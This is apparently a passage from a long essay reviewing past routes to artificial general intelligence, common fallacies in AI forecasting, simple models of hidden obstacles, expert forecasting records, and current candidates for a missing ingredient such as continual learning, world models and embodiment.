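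In 2012 Dreyfus wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or that AI was even possible. The fallacy does not justify so strong a claim, because an early success can still be weak evidence of progress. Neural networks were already recognising speech on phones that year, and they later led to much more general systems.

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. This left out perception, which turned out to be very difficult to program. The medical expert system MYCIN showed the same pattern, since it could choose drugs for meningitis but accepted amniotic fluid as a sample from a male patient.

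Progress since 2021 has complicated this point. Mitchell counted conversation among the hardest things for machines and solving complex mathematical problems among the easier ones, but the same language models now do both. Conversation may have become easier because people have left an enormous written record of it. They have left no comparable record of walking through a crowd. What is hard for people still seems to be a poor guide to what will be hard for machines, judging by the models that advised people to walk to the car wash.

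Mitchell takes a third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from a 1976 article by Drew McDermott, who later became a critic of logic. A programmer who calls part of a program UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. It is easy to criticize AM on these grounds, because a person supplied names such as "Goldbach's conjecture". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar test to Cyc in a debate that began in 2008. If someone replaced every English name with a random symbol, Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Yudkowsky thought almost nothing in Cyc would still count as knowledge of the real world.

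Language models do well on this test. They already receive words as arbitrary numbers, so their abilities cannot come from the names. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whether or not anyone says the model "understood" the problem. But a misleading name doesn't show that a method is a dead end, since newspapers called the perceptron, an early neural network, an electronic brain in 1958.

Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, since a program can pass a test of "reading comprehension" by using shortcuts in the questions. Caution is still warranted, because the Winograd schemas also contained such clues.

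The last fallacy she describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that people's abstract ideas depend on their bodies and emotions, and criticises researchers who expect that enough computing power can replace these. One of her examples is Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that understanding documents as people do would probably take networks with trillions of connections, and that hardware engineers would provide them. Much larger networks did gain most of this ability without bodies, though they may have drawn on bodily experience indirectly, through the human writing they learned from. But all seven routes mostly left out the body, so this omission can't explain why neural networks kept improving when the others stopped.

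### One key or many parts

Most people who named a key problem assumed that one existed, but Marvin Minsky came to reject this. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, he asked what trick makes people intelligent and answered that "the trick is that there is no trick". People can go through life without ever mistaking a window for a door, and Minsky thought this reliability came from having many imperfect methods. When one fails, another part of the mind supplies a different one, and people remember which methods failed before.

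*Examining the Society of Mind* lists three things that Minsky did not look for: a universal method of inference, an all-purpose representation and a unifying mathematical theory. Resolution, Cyc's language and AIXI are respective examples. Cyc's engineers later moved some way towards Minsky's view when they came to rely on special-purpose reasoners. These made Cyc more practical but not generally intelligent, so combining diverse methods was not enough either, at least when people had to write every part.

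Others expect intelligence to have a simple core, sometimes called a "secret sauce". *Secret sauce for intelligence* lists several versions of this claim, including that a few large insights will produce AGI and that people will be able to understand how intelligence works. One argument from evolution is that humans are far better at science than chimpanzees, although the two species separated fairly recently, so perhaps a single important addition made the difference. But the cause could also have been a larger brain, or a minor adjustment that let existing abilities work together.

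Another argument is that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. This limits how much of intelligence can be inborn. But even 1 per cent of the genome would be 7.5 megabytes, about as much as a dozen novels, which leaves room for many separate mechanisms rather than just one idea.

In his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. Hanson expected thousands of small improvements, together with a vast amount of knowledge and computing power. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of GPT-4, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, which Hanson had thought promising, was not. But Yudkowsky had also said that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably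 run a mind about as smart as a person's, and progress came from using enormously more computing power.

The number of insights is harder to score because the count depends on what qualifies as an insight. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists six landmarks on the way to current language models: neural networks, multi-layer networks, modern deep learning, the transformer, human feedback and reasoning before answering. Six is close to Yudkowsky's estimate, but the list leaves out backpropagation, graphics processors and the collection of huge datasets, without which the six would have achieved little. It also leaves out the many small improvements that Hanson had in mind.

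Large language models support the simple-core view in that a fairly simple design, trained mainly to predict text, learned tasks that once needed separate programs. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in their scores.

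A single factor can come from several separate abilities. If a company has separate teams for mathematics, programming and translation, and each team improves the next model, all three scores will rise together even if the teams' work has nothing in common. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" world where one underlying ability improves everything. It found a weaker second pattern in the scores, in which Anthropic's Claude models were better at agentic tasks than their general level suggested, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it matches what Anthropic chose to work on.

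The general factor may also have weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on a set of four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. In tests of people, one factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent. The fall is consistent with models becoming more specialised, but the figures come from eight models in the earlier period and only four in the later one, so they are not strong evidence of a change.

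Kim and colleagues found a closer match to Minsky's society in the models' written reasoning. They compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, a model from the same family that lacked R1's training on reasoning, on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. On a chemistry problem, R1's reasoning included objections to its own assumptions and considered alternatives, while V3's went straight to a wrong answer.

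Researchers also trained small models on an arithmetic game and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. The models began writing questions about their own reasoning, though they weren't rewarded for it. Models first trained on examples of dialogue improved faster than those first trained on monologues. These experiments suggest that the internal debate helps and isn't just a style of writing, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything it computes.

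This is good evidence that a capable mind has many parts, but nobody designed the parts separately. A single network produced all the perspectives, and a general training method strengthened them because they led to correct answers. So Minsky may be mostly right about what a capable mind contains, and the supporters of a simple core may be mostly right about how to produce one. Sutton's bitter lesson is compatible with both views.

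The two sides still disagree about how far such a method will generalise without new data for each subject. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on an unusual task they were not trained on. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

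## Forecasting general intelligence from one key problem

Whether intelligence has one missing part or many also affects when to expect it. Forecasts from a key problem usually have this form:

1. X is the last obstacle to AGI.
2. Researchers will solve X in about n years.
3. Therefore AGI is about n years away.

The inference fails if the estimate of n years is wrong or if solving X uncovers another obstacle. Both happened with chess. A computer took forty years to beat the world champion, instead of the ten Simon had forecast, and general intelligence did not follow.

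The mathematician I. J. Good made an unusually clear forecast of this kind in 1962, which Muehlhauser quotes. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so Good reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would happen by 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess. He also chose the wrong problem, since developers have built models that write essays and prove theorems without first building a machine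 with a lizard's intelligence.

The second premise is weakest when X needs a new idea. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguished insight from "grind", or progress through work and money. People predict grind fairly well, as the release dates of video games show. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom forecast when someone will solve such a problem, though the age of the hypothesis was a sign that a proof was probably not close. A missing insight for AGI would be even harder to forecast, because nobody knows what it is.

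Fourteen years later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. An estimate of n can therefore be much too long as well as much too short.

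### A model of hidden obstacles

The first premise holds only if people can see all the obstacles in advance. Engineers working on driverless cars could not, according to Second Thoughts' 2023 essay *The AI Progress Paradox*. They had to keep a car in its lane before they could learn about debris on the road, and they had to drive many more miles before they met emergency crews, wet concrete and people who put traffic cones on the bonnet to confuse the car.

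A simple model illustrates how much this can matter, though its numbers do not come from data. Suppose every obstacle takes five years to solve, and solving it reveals another with probability q. The expected number of obstacles is 1 + q + q<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − q), so the mean wait is 5/(1 − q) years.

| q | Chance that the present obstacle is the last | Mean number of obstacles | Mean wait | Chance of waiting more than 25 years |
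|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 5 years | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 10 years | 3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5 | 25 years | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | 50 years | 59% |

Someone who assumes each obstacle is the last forecasts five years every time. At q = 0.8, they are wrong four times on average before being right. Someone who knows q forecasts 25 years and repeats that forecast whenever a new obstacle appears, because the expected number still to come hasn't changed. After a few decades this looks foolish, but each forecast was right on average, so a date that keeps receding doesn't prove that the forecaster was careless.

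Nobody knows q, and the past routes provide little information about it. Chess and text prediction are almost the only cases in which researchers solved the key problem and could then see what was still missing. Someone who first considers every value of q equally likely, then learns that something was still missing in both cases, should be 90 per cent sure that q is between 0.37 and 0.98. The corresponding mean waits are 8 and 295 years.

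Even this wide range assumes the two cases are comparable. Chess is a single game, whereas text prediction covers most subjects people write about, so solving text prediction probably left much less undone. If q falls as the field advances, estimates based on the early cases overstate the wait. For example, if q starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.2 with each solved obstacle, the mean wait is about 13 years instead of 25.

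The model also assumes that researchers solve obstacles one at a time and at the same speed. With exactly five obstacles, this takes 25 years, but other assumptions give very different results:

- All five obstacles are visible now, and a separate team works on each. If each team has the same chance of success every year and needs five years on average, the last one finishes after about 11 years.
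- Solving the first obstacle provides a method that solves each of the others in a year. The wait is then nine years.
- There are five possible insights, and any one of them is enough. If each would take 25 years on average, with the same chance every year, the first arrives after an average of five years. Armstrong and Sotala considered this possibility but thought that forecasters would need good grounds for assuming it.

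Neural networks fit the second assumption best, because similar training methods overcame obstacles in translation, image recognition and Go that had once needed separate research programmes.

The number of obstacles and the time each one takes are easy to confuse. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Tsvi and Abram, who gave about even odds of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. An audience member compared their exchange to whack-a-mole, because an optimist can suggest a repair for each flaw someone names in language models, but after enough rounds people should expect flaws that nobody has named yet. This is an argument for a high q. Abram replied that AI developers can try again as often as they like, and that models may become good enough at AI research to remove the remaining flaws themselves. The reply is reasonable, but it concerns the five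 years per obstacle, not q. With one year per obstacle, even q = 0.8 gives a mean wait of only five years.

### Public forecasts from 1956 to 1973

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of the optimism is beyond dispute. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But two of the most famous quotations from the period are weaker evidence of it than they seem.

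The first is Simon's statement in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant AGI, because the same passage expects people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. This defence is only partly convincing. Simon separated what machines would be able to do technologically from what they would do economically, and people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The passage can therefore be read as predicting machines that could do all human work, even if people kept some of the jobs.

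The second quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quotes Minsky as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot in the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited the robot with abilities far beyond its own. The quotation is best left out of Minsky's forecasting record, though this changes the record little because it still includes his 1967 forecast.

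Other researchers were much less certain. By 1972 John McCarthy thought that the fundamental problems had probably not been identified, and that AGI might take five years or five hundred. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said that an IBM 704 might need only a larger memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was more confident that the machine could learn to read print faster than people. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" For comparison, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

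A survey is better evidence than quotations, because it includes people who would not have made a public forecast. The only early one is from 1972, and Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported it. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field:

| Expected wait for human-level AI | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
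| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

The largest group chose a date after 2022, and its answer has proved the most accurate. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, which mostly gave thirty to forty. The survey offered only about five options, so some respondents may have rounded up. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is also unclear how the organisers ran the survey. Still, most of these scientists clearly did not expect AGI soon, and the common belief that the whole field did is based on a few prominent people.

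### Expert forecasts and a misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala tried to measure the overall forecasting record using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. They reduced each of the 95 predictions that gave a date for AGI to a single year. Research on expertise had already made them pessimistic, because experts do well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage.

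They tested two popular theories. One is that people expect AGI just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life. The other is that people always predict AGI is about twenty years away. The data gave this some support, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and that both resembled earlier forecasters who had already failed.

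The comparison with non-experts came from a mistake. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, the database has no column for whether a person is an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible answers. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and several others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by occupation:

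| Group | Predicted AGI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are thin. This shows only that the study gave no good reason to think AI researchers and outsiders forecast the same, not that the researchers forecast better. RAND's review quotes the original conclusion without mentioning the error. Language models wrote most of the review's text, and human researchers checked it.

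The sample has other problems. MIRI, whose researchers assembled the database, notes that people who thought AGI was near were probably more likely to make public predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The comparison with past failures is also biased, because by 2012 only predictions with early dates could have failed.

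Disagreement among forecasters is better evidence of unreliability. When their dates differ by a century, most of them must be far off, though AI Impacts points out that the spread may still be informative. Some forecasts also look better now than when they were made. A 2012 forecast of AGI in 15 to 25 years implies a date between 2027 and 2037, which no longer looks foolish.

### The same mistake in reverse

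Sceptics have often made the reverse inference, arguing that machines cannot do task T until researchers solve X, and that T is far away because X is. This argument fails when another method does T without solving X, or when training a machine to do T also solves enough of X.

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, because the words of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. Muehlhauser found little in Taube's book to support the claim about computers. The same year, Claude Shannon suggested more cautiously that good translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one where groups of components work together and no single component has a simple function. Shannon was right about the organisation, which fairly describes a neural network, but new machines weren't needed because programmers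 could create neural networks in software and run them on digital computers.

Optimists about chess and sceptics such as Hubert Dreyfus both assumed that playing great chess requires human-like thought, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. *The AI Progress Paradox* gives a later example. Around 2018, almost anyone would have said that getting a top mark in AP Biology, an American school exam, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 got one in 2023, apparently with shallow reasoning and a huge amount of knowledge.

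Sceptics sometimes have good reason to choose a new test after a machine passes the old one, though people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes nobody can tell what a test leaves out until a machine passes it. But this defence also weakens the sceptics' original argument, because if a machine can pass a test without a certain ability, then failing that test was never good evidence that the ability was missing.

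Mathematical proof is the most striking recent case. In the 2025 debate with Tsvi, even the more optimistic Abram reported that language models asked to prove a new theorem usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and that newer models only made the mistake harder to spot. Tsvi regarded poor performance on truly novel tasks as a reason to doubt that such models had the makings of a strong mind. A year later, models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs don't show whether the models gained the creativity they had lacked or whether proving new theorems takes less creativity than people thought.

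### Whether six failures predict a seventh

The failure of every earlier route doesn't show that neural networks will fail too. Neural networks themselves would have been on any list of failed routes made in 1970 or 2000. People also choose their cases when they already know the results. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied five well-known predictions, including those of the Dartmouth workshop and Dreyfus. When Armstrong posted the paper online, a reader objected that Dreyfus was included only because he had been partly right, which would make experts look worse than outsiders. Another reader replied that the Dartmouth predictions are famous too, and they were wrong. It isn't clear from this exchange which way choosing famous predictions biases the sample, but fame is clearly a poor basis for choosing them.

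Today's developers can also test their method at a scale no earlier group could afford. According to RAND's review, the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is at least a millionfold in ten years. Four technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Cyc cost far less by either estimate: about $500 million over a decade according to the review, and less than half that in total according to Liu. The companies' spending is not proof that the method will work, and it may come partly from fear of falling behind.

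The inference has a deeper problem, which is that successful searches also begin with failures. Someone looking for a lost key in ten drawers may open six empty ones before finding it. What the failures imply about the next attempt depends on what one assumes about the search:

| Assumption | Chance of success before any attempt | Chance for the seventh attempt after six failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of ten routes works | 10% | 25% |
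| Half the time one of ten routes works, otherwise none does | 5% | 7% |
| Routes succeed at an unknown fixed rate, with all rates equally likely at first | 50% | 12.5% |

The same six failures raise the chance under the first two assumptions and lower it under the third. None of these assumptions describes AI research well, because the routes were not equally promising and researchers learned from them. The record of neural networks themselves is also far more informative than the failures of Cyc or MYCIN.

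### Forecasts from trends

Some forecasters avoid naming a key problem. They ask many people, or extend a measured trend. RAND's review compares the main methods:

| Method | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | The 2023 survey gave even odds of machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the survey of 2022 | The wording can change the answer by decades |
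| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus users' median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026 | The questions use a narrower and easier definition of AGI |
| Computing power compared with the brain | A 2020 model gave about 2050, and newer data give about 2030 | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude |
| Benchmarks | Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024 | Models soon reach the top, and test questions leak into training data |
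| Length of tasks | The length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | The tasks are mainly in software |

RAND's reviewers consider the general shift towards earlier dates a fairly robust signal because it appears across several forecasting methods. But the methods are less independent than they look, since survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read one another's forecasts. The reviewers warn that these communities share social networks and may make the same errors.

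Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. When researchers instead estimated the date for full automation of labour, their median was 2116, 69 years later. That question also involves deployment in the economy, but a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job too. Such a large gap suggests that many respondents did not have a stable view.

A high benchmark score may not reflect the ability people care about. In one test of whether benchmark questions had leaked into training data, GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option from MMLU 57 per cent of the time. In a controlled trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people's impressions of progress may still be unreliable.

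Task length is easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, this was almost five hours. A forty-hour task is eight times as long, or three doublings, so agents would reach it in about September 2027 if the length doubled every seven months. At the faster pace of recent data, they would reach it in late 2026 or early 2027. They would still be unreliable at that point, because an agent that succeeds at half of its week-long tasks would complete four in a row only about 6 per cent of the time, if the results were independent.

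Extending any of these trends requires a reason to expect it to continue. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued partly because manufacturers adopted it as a target. For AI, Abram argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around human level. Tsvi replied that models learn from data that people produced, so progress might stop there. Abram accepted this but expected newer training methods, which reward correct answers, to raise that limit, as they now have at least in mathematics.

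Forecasting a date for AGI also requires choosing a threshold, which again assumes that reaching it is sufficient for AGI. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power assume that AGI will follow once computers match it. Armstrong and Sotala observed that this is valid only if AGI needs no new insights, which forecasters often did not try to show. Forecasts based on task length have the same problem, because nobody knows whether agents that can finish a month's or a year's work would have general intelligence.

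RAND's reviewers have little confidence in specific dates and recommend deciding in advance which observations should change people's plans. Their examples include AI agents completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's own research by August 2026.

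## Today's candidates for the missing piece

People who think current systems still lack something can also decide in advance what would change their minds. Not everyone agrees that anything is missing. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI suggested, with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Others named obstacles in 2025 and 2026, and some of their lists are already out of date.

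In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller and smaller tasks), long-term memory and consistency. He also wanted systems that could invent conjectures, not just prove existing ones. He still expected AGI in three to five years. Reasoning no longer belongs on the list, at least in mathematics. Hierarchical planning is hard to call missing now that agents complete programming tasks that take people hours. Inventing conjectures has held up better as a missing ability, since the most famous proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra still lacked a creative spark.

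### Continual learning

Continual learning means improving through experience without losing earlier abilities. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model can adapt within a conversation, but when the conversation ends, it loses what it learned unless other software saves a record. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong.

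In June 2025 Patel thought that an AI that learned on the job and pooled the experience of all its copies might quickly become a superintelligence, with no further advance in algorithms. This is close to claiming that continual learning is sufficient, a view he no longer held by December. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observed that researchers had already solved several problems he once considered sufficient, including reasoning and learning from a few examples, yet AI still could not automate 95 per cent of knowledge work. He likewise expected that by 2030 continual learning would have progressed greatly and he would be naming other missing pieces.

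Patel also gave dates that others can check. He put even odds on AI handling a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and on AI being able by 2032 to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

One remedy is to store lessons outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a system that turns feedback on each task into short written insights, which the model retrieves when relevant. Corrections raised one model's success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

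*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested systems of this kind on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. These scores are low, but they don't measure how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would get almost the same scores, passing 46 per cent of the assignments and finishing 24 per cent of the tasks.

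The other remedy changes the weights, at the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were taught twenty facts one after another. Even when a model stopped using a fact, its probabilities sometimes still showed a trace of it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found that updating the weights during use caused less forgetting than keeping past examples in the model's input, though they tested this on only one adversarial task.

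In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Liu gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model diagnosed its mistakes and edited the weights directly, without ordinary training, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in one family made no edits or damaged themselves. The result is surprising, but learning from graded problems is very different from learning an employer's taste over six months, as the video editor in Patel's example does.

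Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His proposed solution builds on continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few little-used units so that a network can continue to learn. The method's main published tests, from 2024, concern this ability to keep learning, which is a different problem from remembering old material.

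### Data efficiency

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, they lack a way to learn more from each example. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because children also learn by seeing and touching things.

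Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would reason better than people after reading far less than they do. That is a higher standard than AGI requires, because a machine that could do what people can do would qualify even if it needed the whole internet to learn how.

Data efficiency matters most where data is scarce. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model for this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and most jobs contain many such small tasks, so Patel argues that training a model for each would cost more than it saved.

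AI companies pay experts to write large numbers of questions and worked answers. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, compares this to the expert-system era and takes it as a sign that AI models lack the core of learning. The comparison is fair about the labour involved, but a rule in MYCIN covered only the cases it described, while a network can also apply what it learns from an example to similar cases.

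### World models

Yann LeCun, whose image networks helped revive the field, thinks the missing piece is a world model that predicts what will happen next, including the consequences of an agent's own actions. He thinks AGI may come from deep learning, but not from language models. Video has no units like tokens, and there are too many possible next frames for a model to give each one a probability. LeCun's design therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next scene. If a glass is falling, the summary might include that the glass will break, but not the shape of each shard.

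In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. Afterwards it could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects, and succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the method is useful, but not that AGI requires it.

In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later models answered such questions easily, which counts against his claim. He could reply that describing a push is much easier than controlling one, so tests with robots are better evidence.

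### Symbols joined to learning

Gary Marcus, who joined Lenat in defending Cyc in 2023, wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. A symbolic rule for multiplication works for any two numbers, but a network may do well only on numbers similar to those in its training data. In a 2020 paper, Marcus listed such a combination as one of four steps towards robust AI, so he treats it as necessary but not sufficient.

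In one sense, current systems already combine neural networks with symbolic systems, because language models write and run programs and use Lean to check proofs. Marcus can reasonably count this in his favour. But the network writes the symbols and determines how they are used, so hand-built symbolic systems play a much smaller part than he and Lenat proposed. And if any use of a calculator counts as a combination, it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute his claim.

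A fairer test is what a network can do without outside software. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This suggests advanced reasoning doesn't require a separate symbolic system, though much longer proofs may still need one to catch errors.

### Reliability

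In 2023 Sutskever said that if language models disappointed economically, the reason would probably be unreliability, because people would have to check every answer. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap with simulated vending machines, and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

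Unlike the other candidates, reliability is a result rather than a mechanism. It is necessary almost by definition if AGI has to do people's work as dependably as people do. It is not sufficient, since a pocket calculator is also reliable. The dispute is over whether present methods can achieve it or whether it needs a new idea.

### Brooks's robots

The idea that a machine needs a body is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1950 Alan Turing recommended trying two approaches. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child.

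Rodney Brooks spent much of his career on a version of the second. In the mid-1980s, a typical robot's software worked in sequence. It sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan and only then moved. A failure at any stage stopped the robot, and the room could change while it was planning. In a 1986 paper Brooks proposed building the software in layers instead, each of which connects the sensors to the motors and produces a complete behaviour:

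1. The lowest layer moves the robot away from obstacles and stops it before it hits anything.
2. The next layer makes it wander about.
3. The third layer picks out distant places and heads for them.

A higher layer can override signals in the layers below, but those layers keep running. If someone steps in front of a robot crossing a room, the lowest layer still makes it swerve. Engineers can test each layer before adding another. Brooks's robot wandered around laboratories and computer rooms, and he planned further layers that would build maps and reason about objects.

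Brooks later argued that a robot rarely needs a detailed internal model because it can look again. Like I. J. Good, he also argued from how quickly human abilities evolved once animals could move and perceive well. He concluded that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can cope with the world. On this view, embodiment is necessary for intelligence and nearly sufficient.

Cog, a humanoid robot his group at MIT began building in 1993, was the most ambitious test. It had a head, a torso and arms, but no legs. The group expected a humanlike body to lead to humanlike concepts, and wanted Cog to develop as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with people. The original plan included the beginnings of language. Cog learned to follow moving things with its cameras and to reach for what it saw, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky. It did not get near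 a young child's abilities before the project ended in the early 2000s.

Cog never gained a child's command of its body, so the project couldn't test whether language and reasoning would have followed easily. The method survived in narrower work. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which used layered behaviours in its Roomba vacuum cleaners.

### Language models in control of a humanoid

Researchers developed language models in the opposite order, starting with text. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a robot's job into steps, but other software had to produce the movements.

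In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues let several models control robots more directly. None ever got a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid up from the floor. The models made progress with the humanoid only when a separate network, already trained for the purpose, handled its movements. Berman and colleagues also had to pause the simulator while the models worked, because real-time control would require about 83 commands a second and the models produced at most 0.4.

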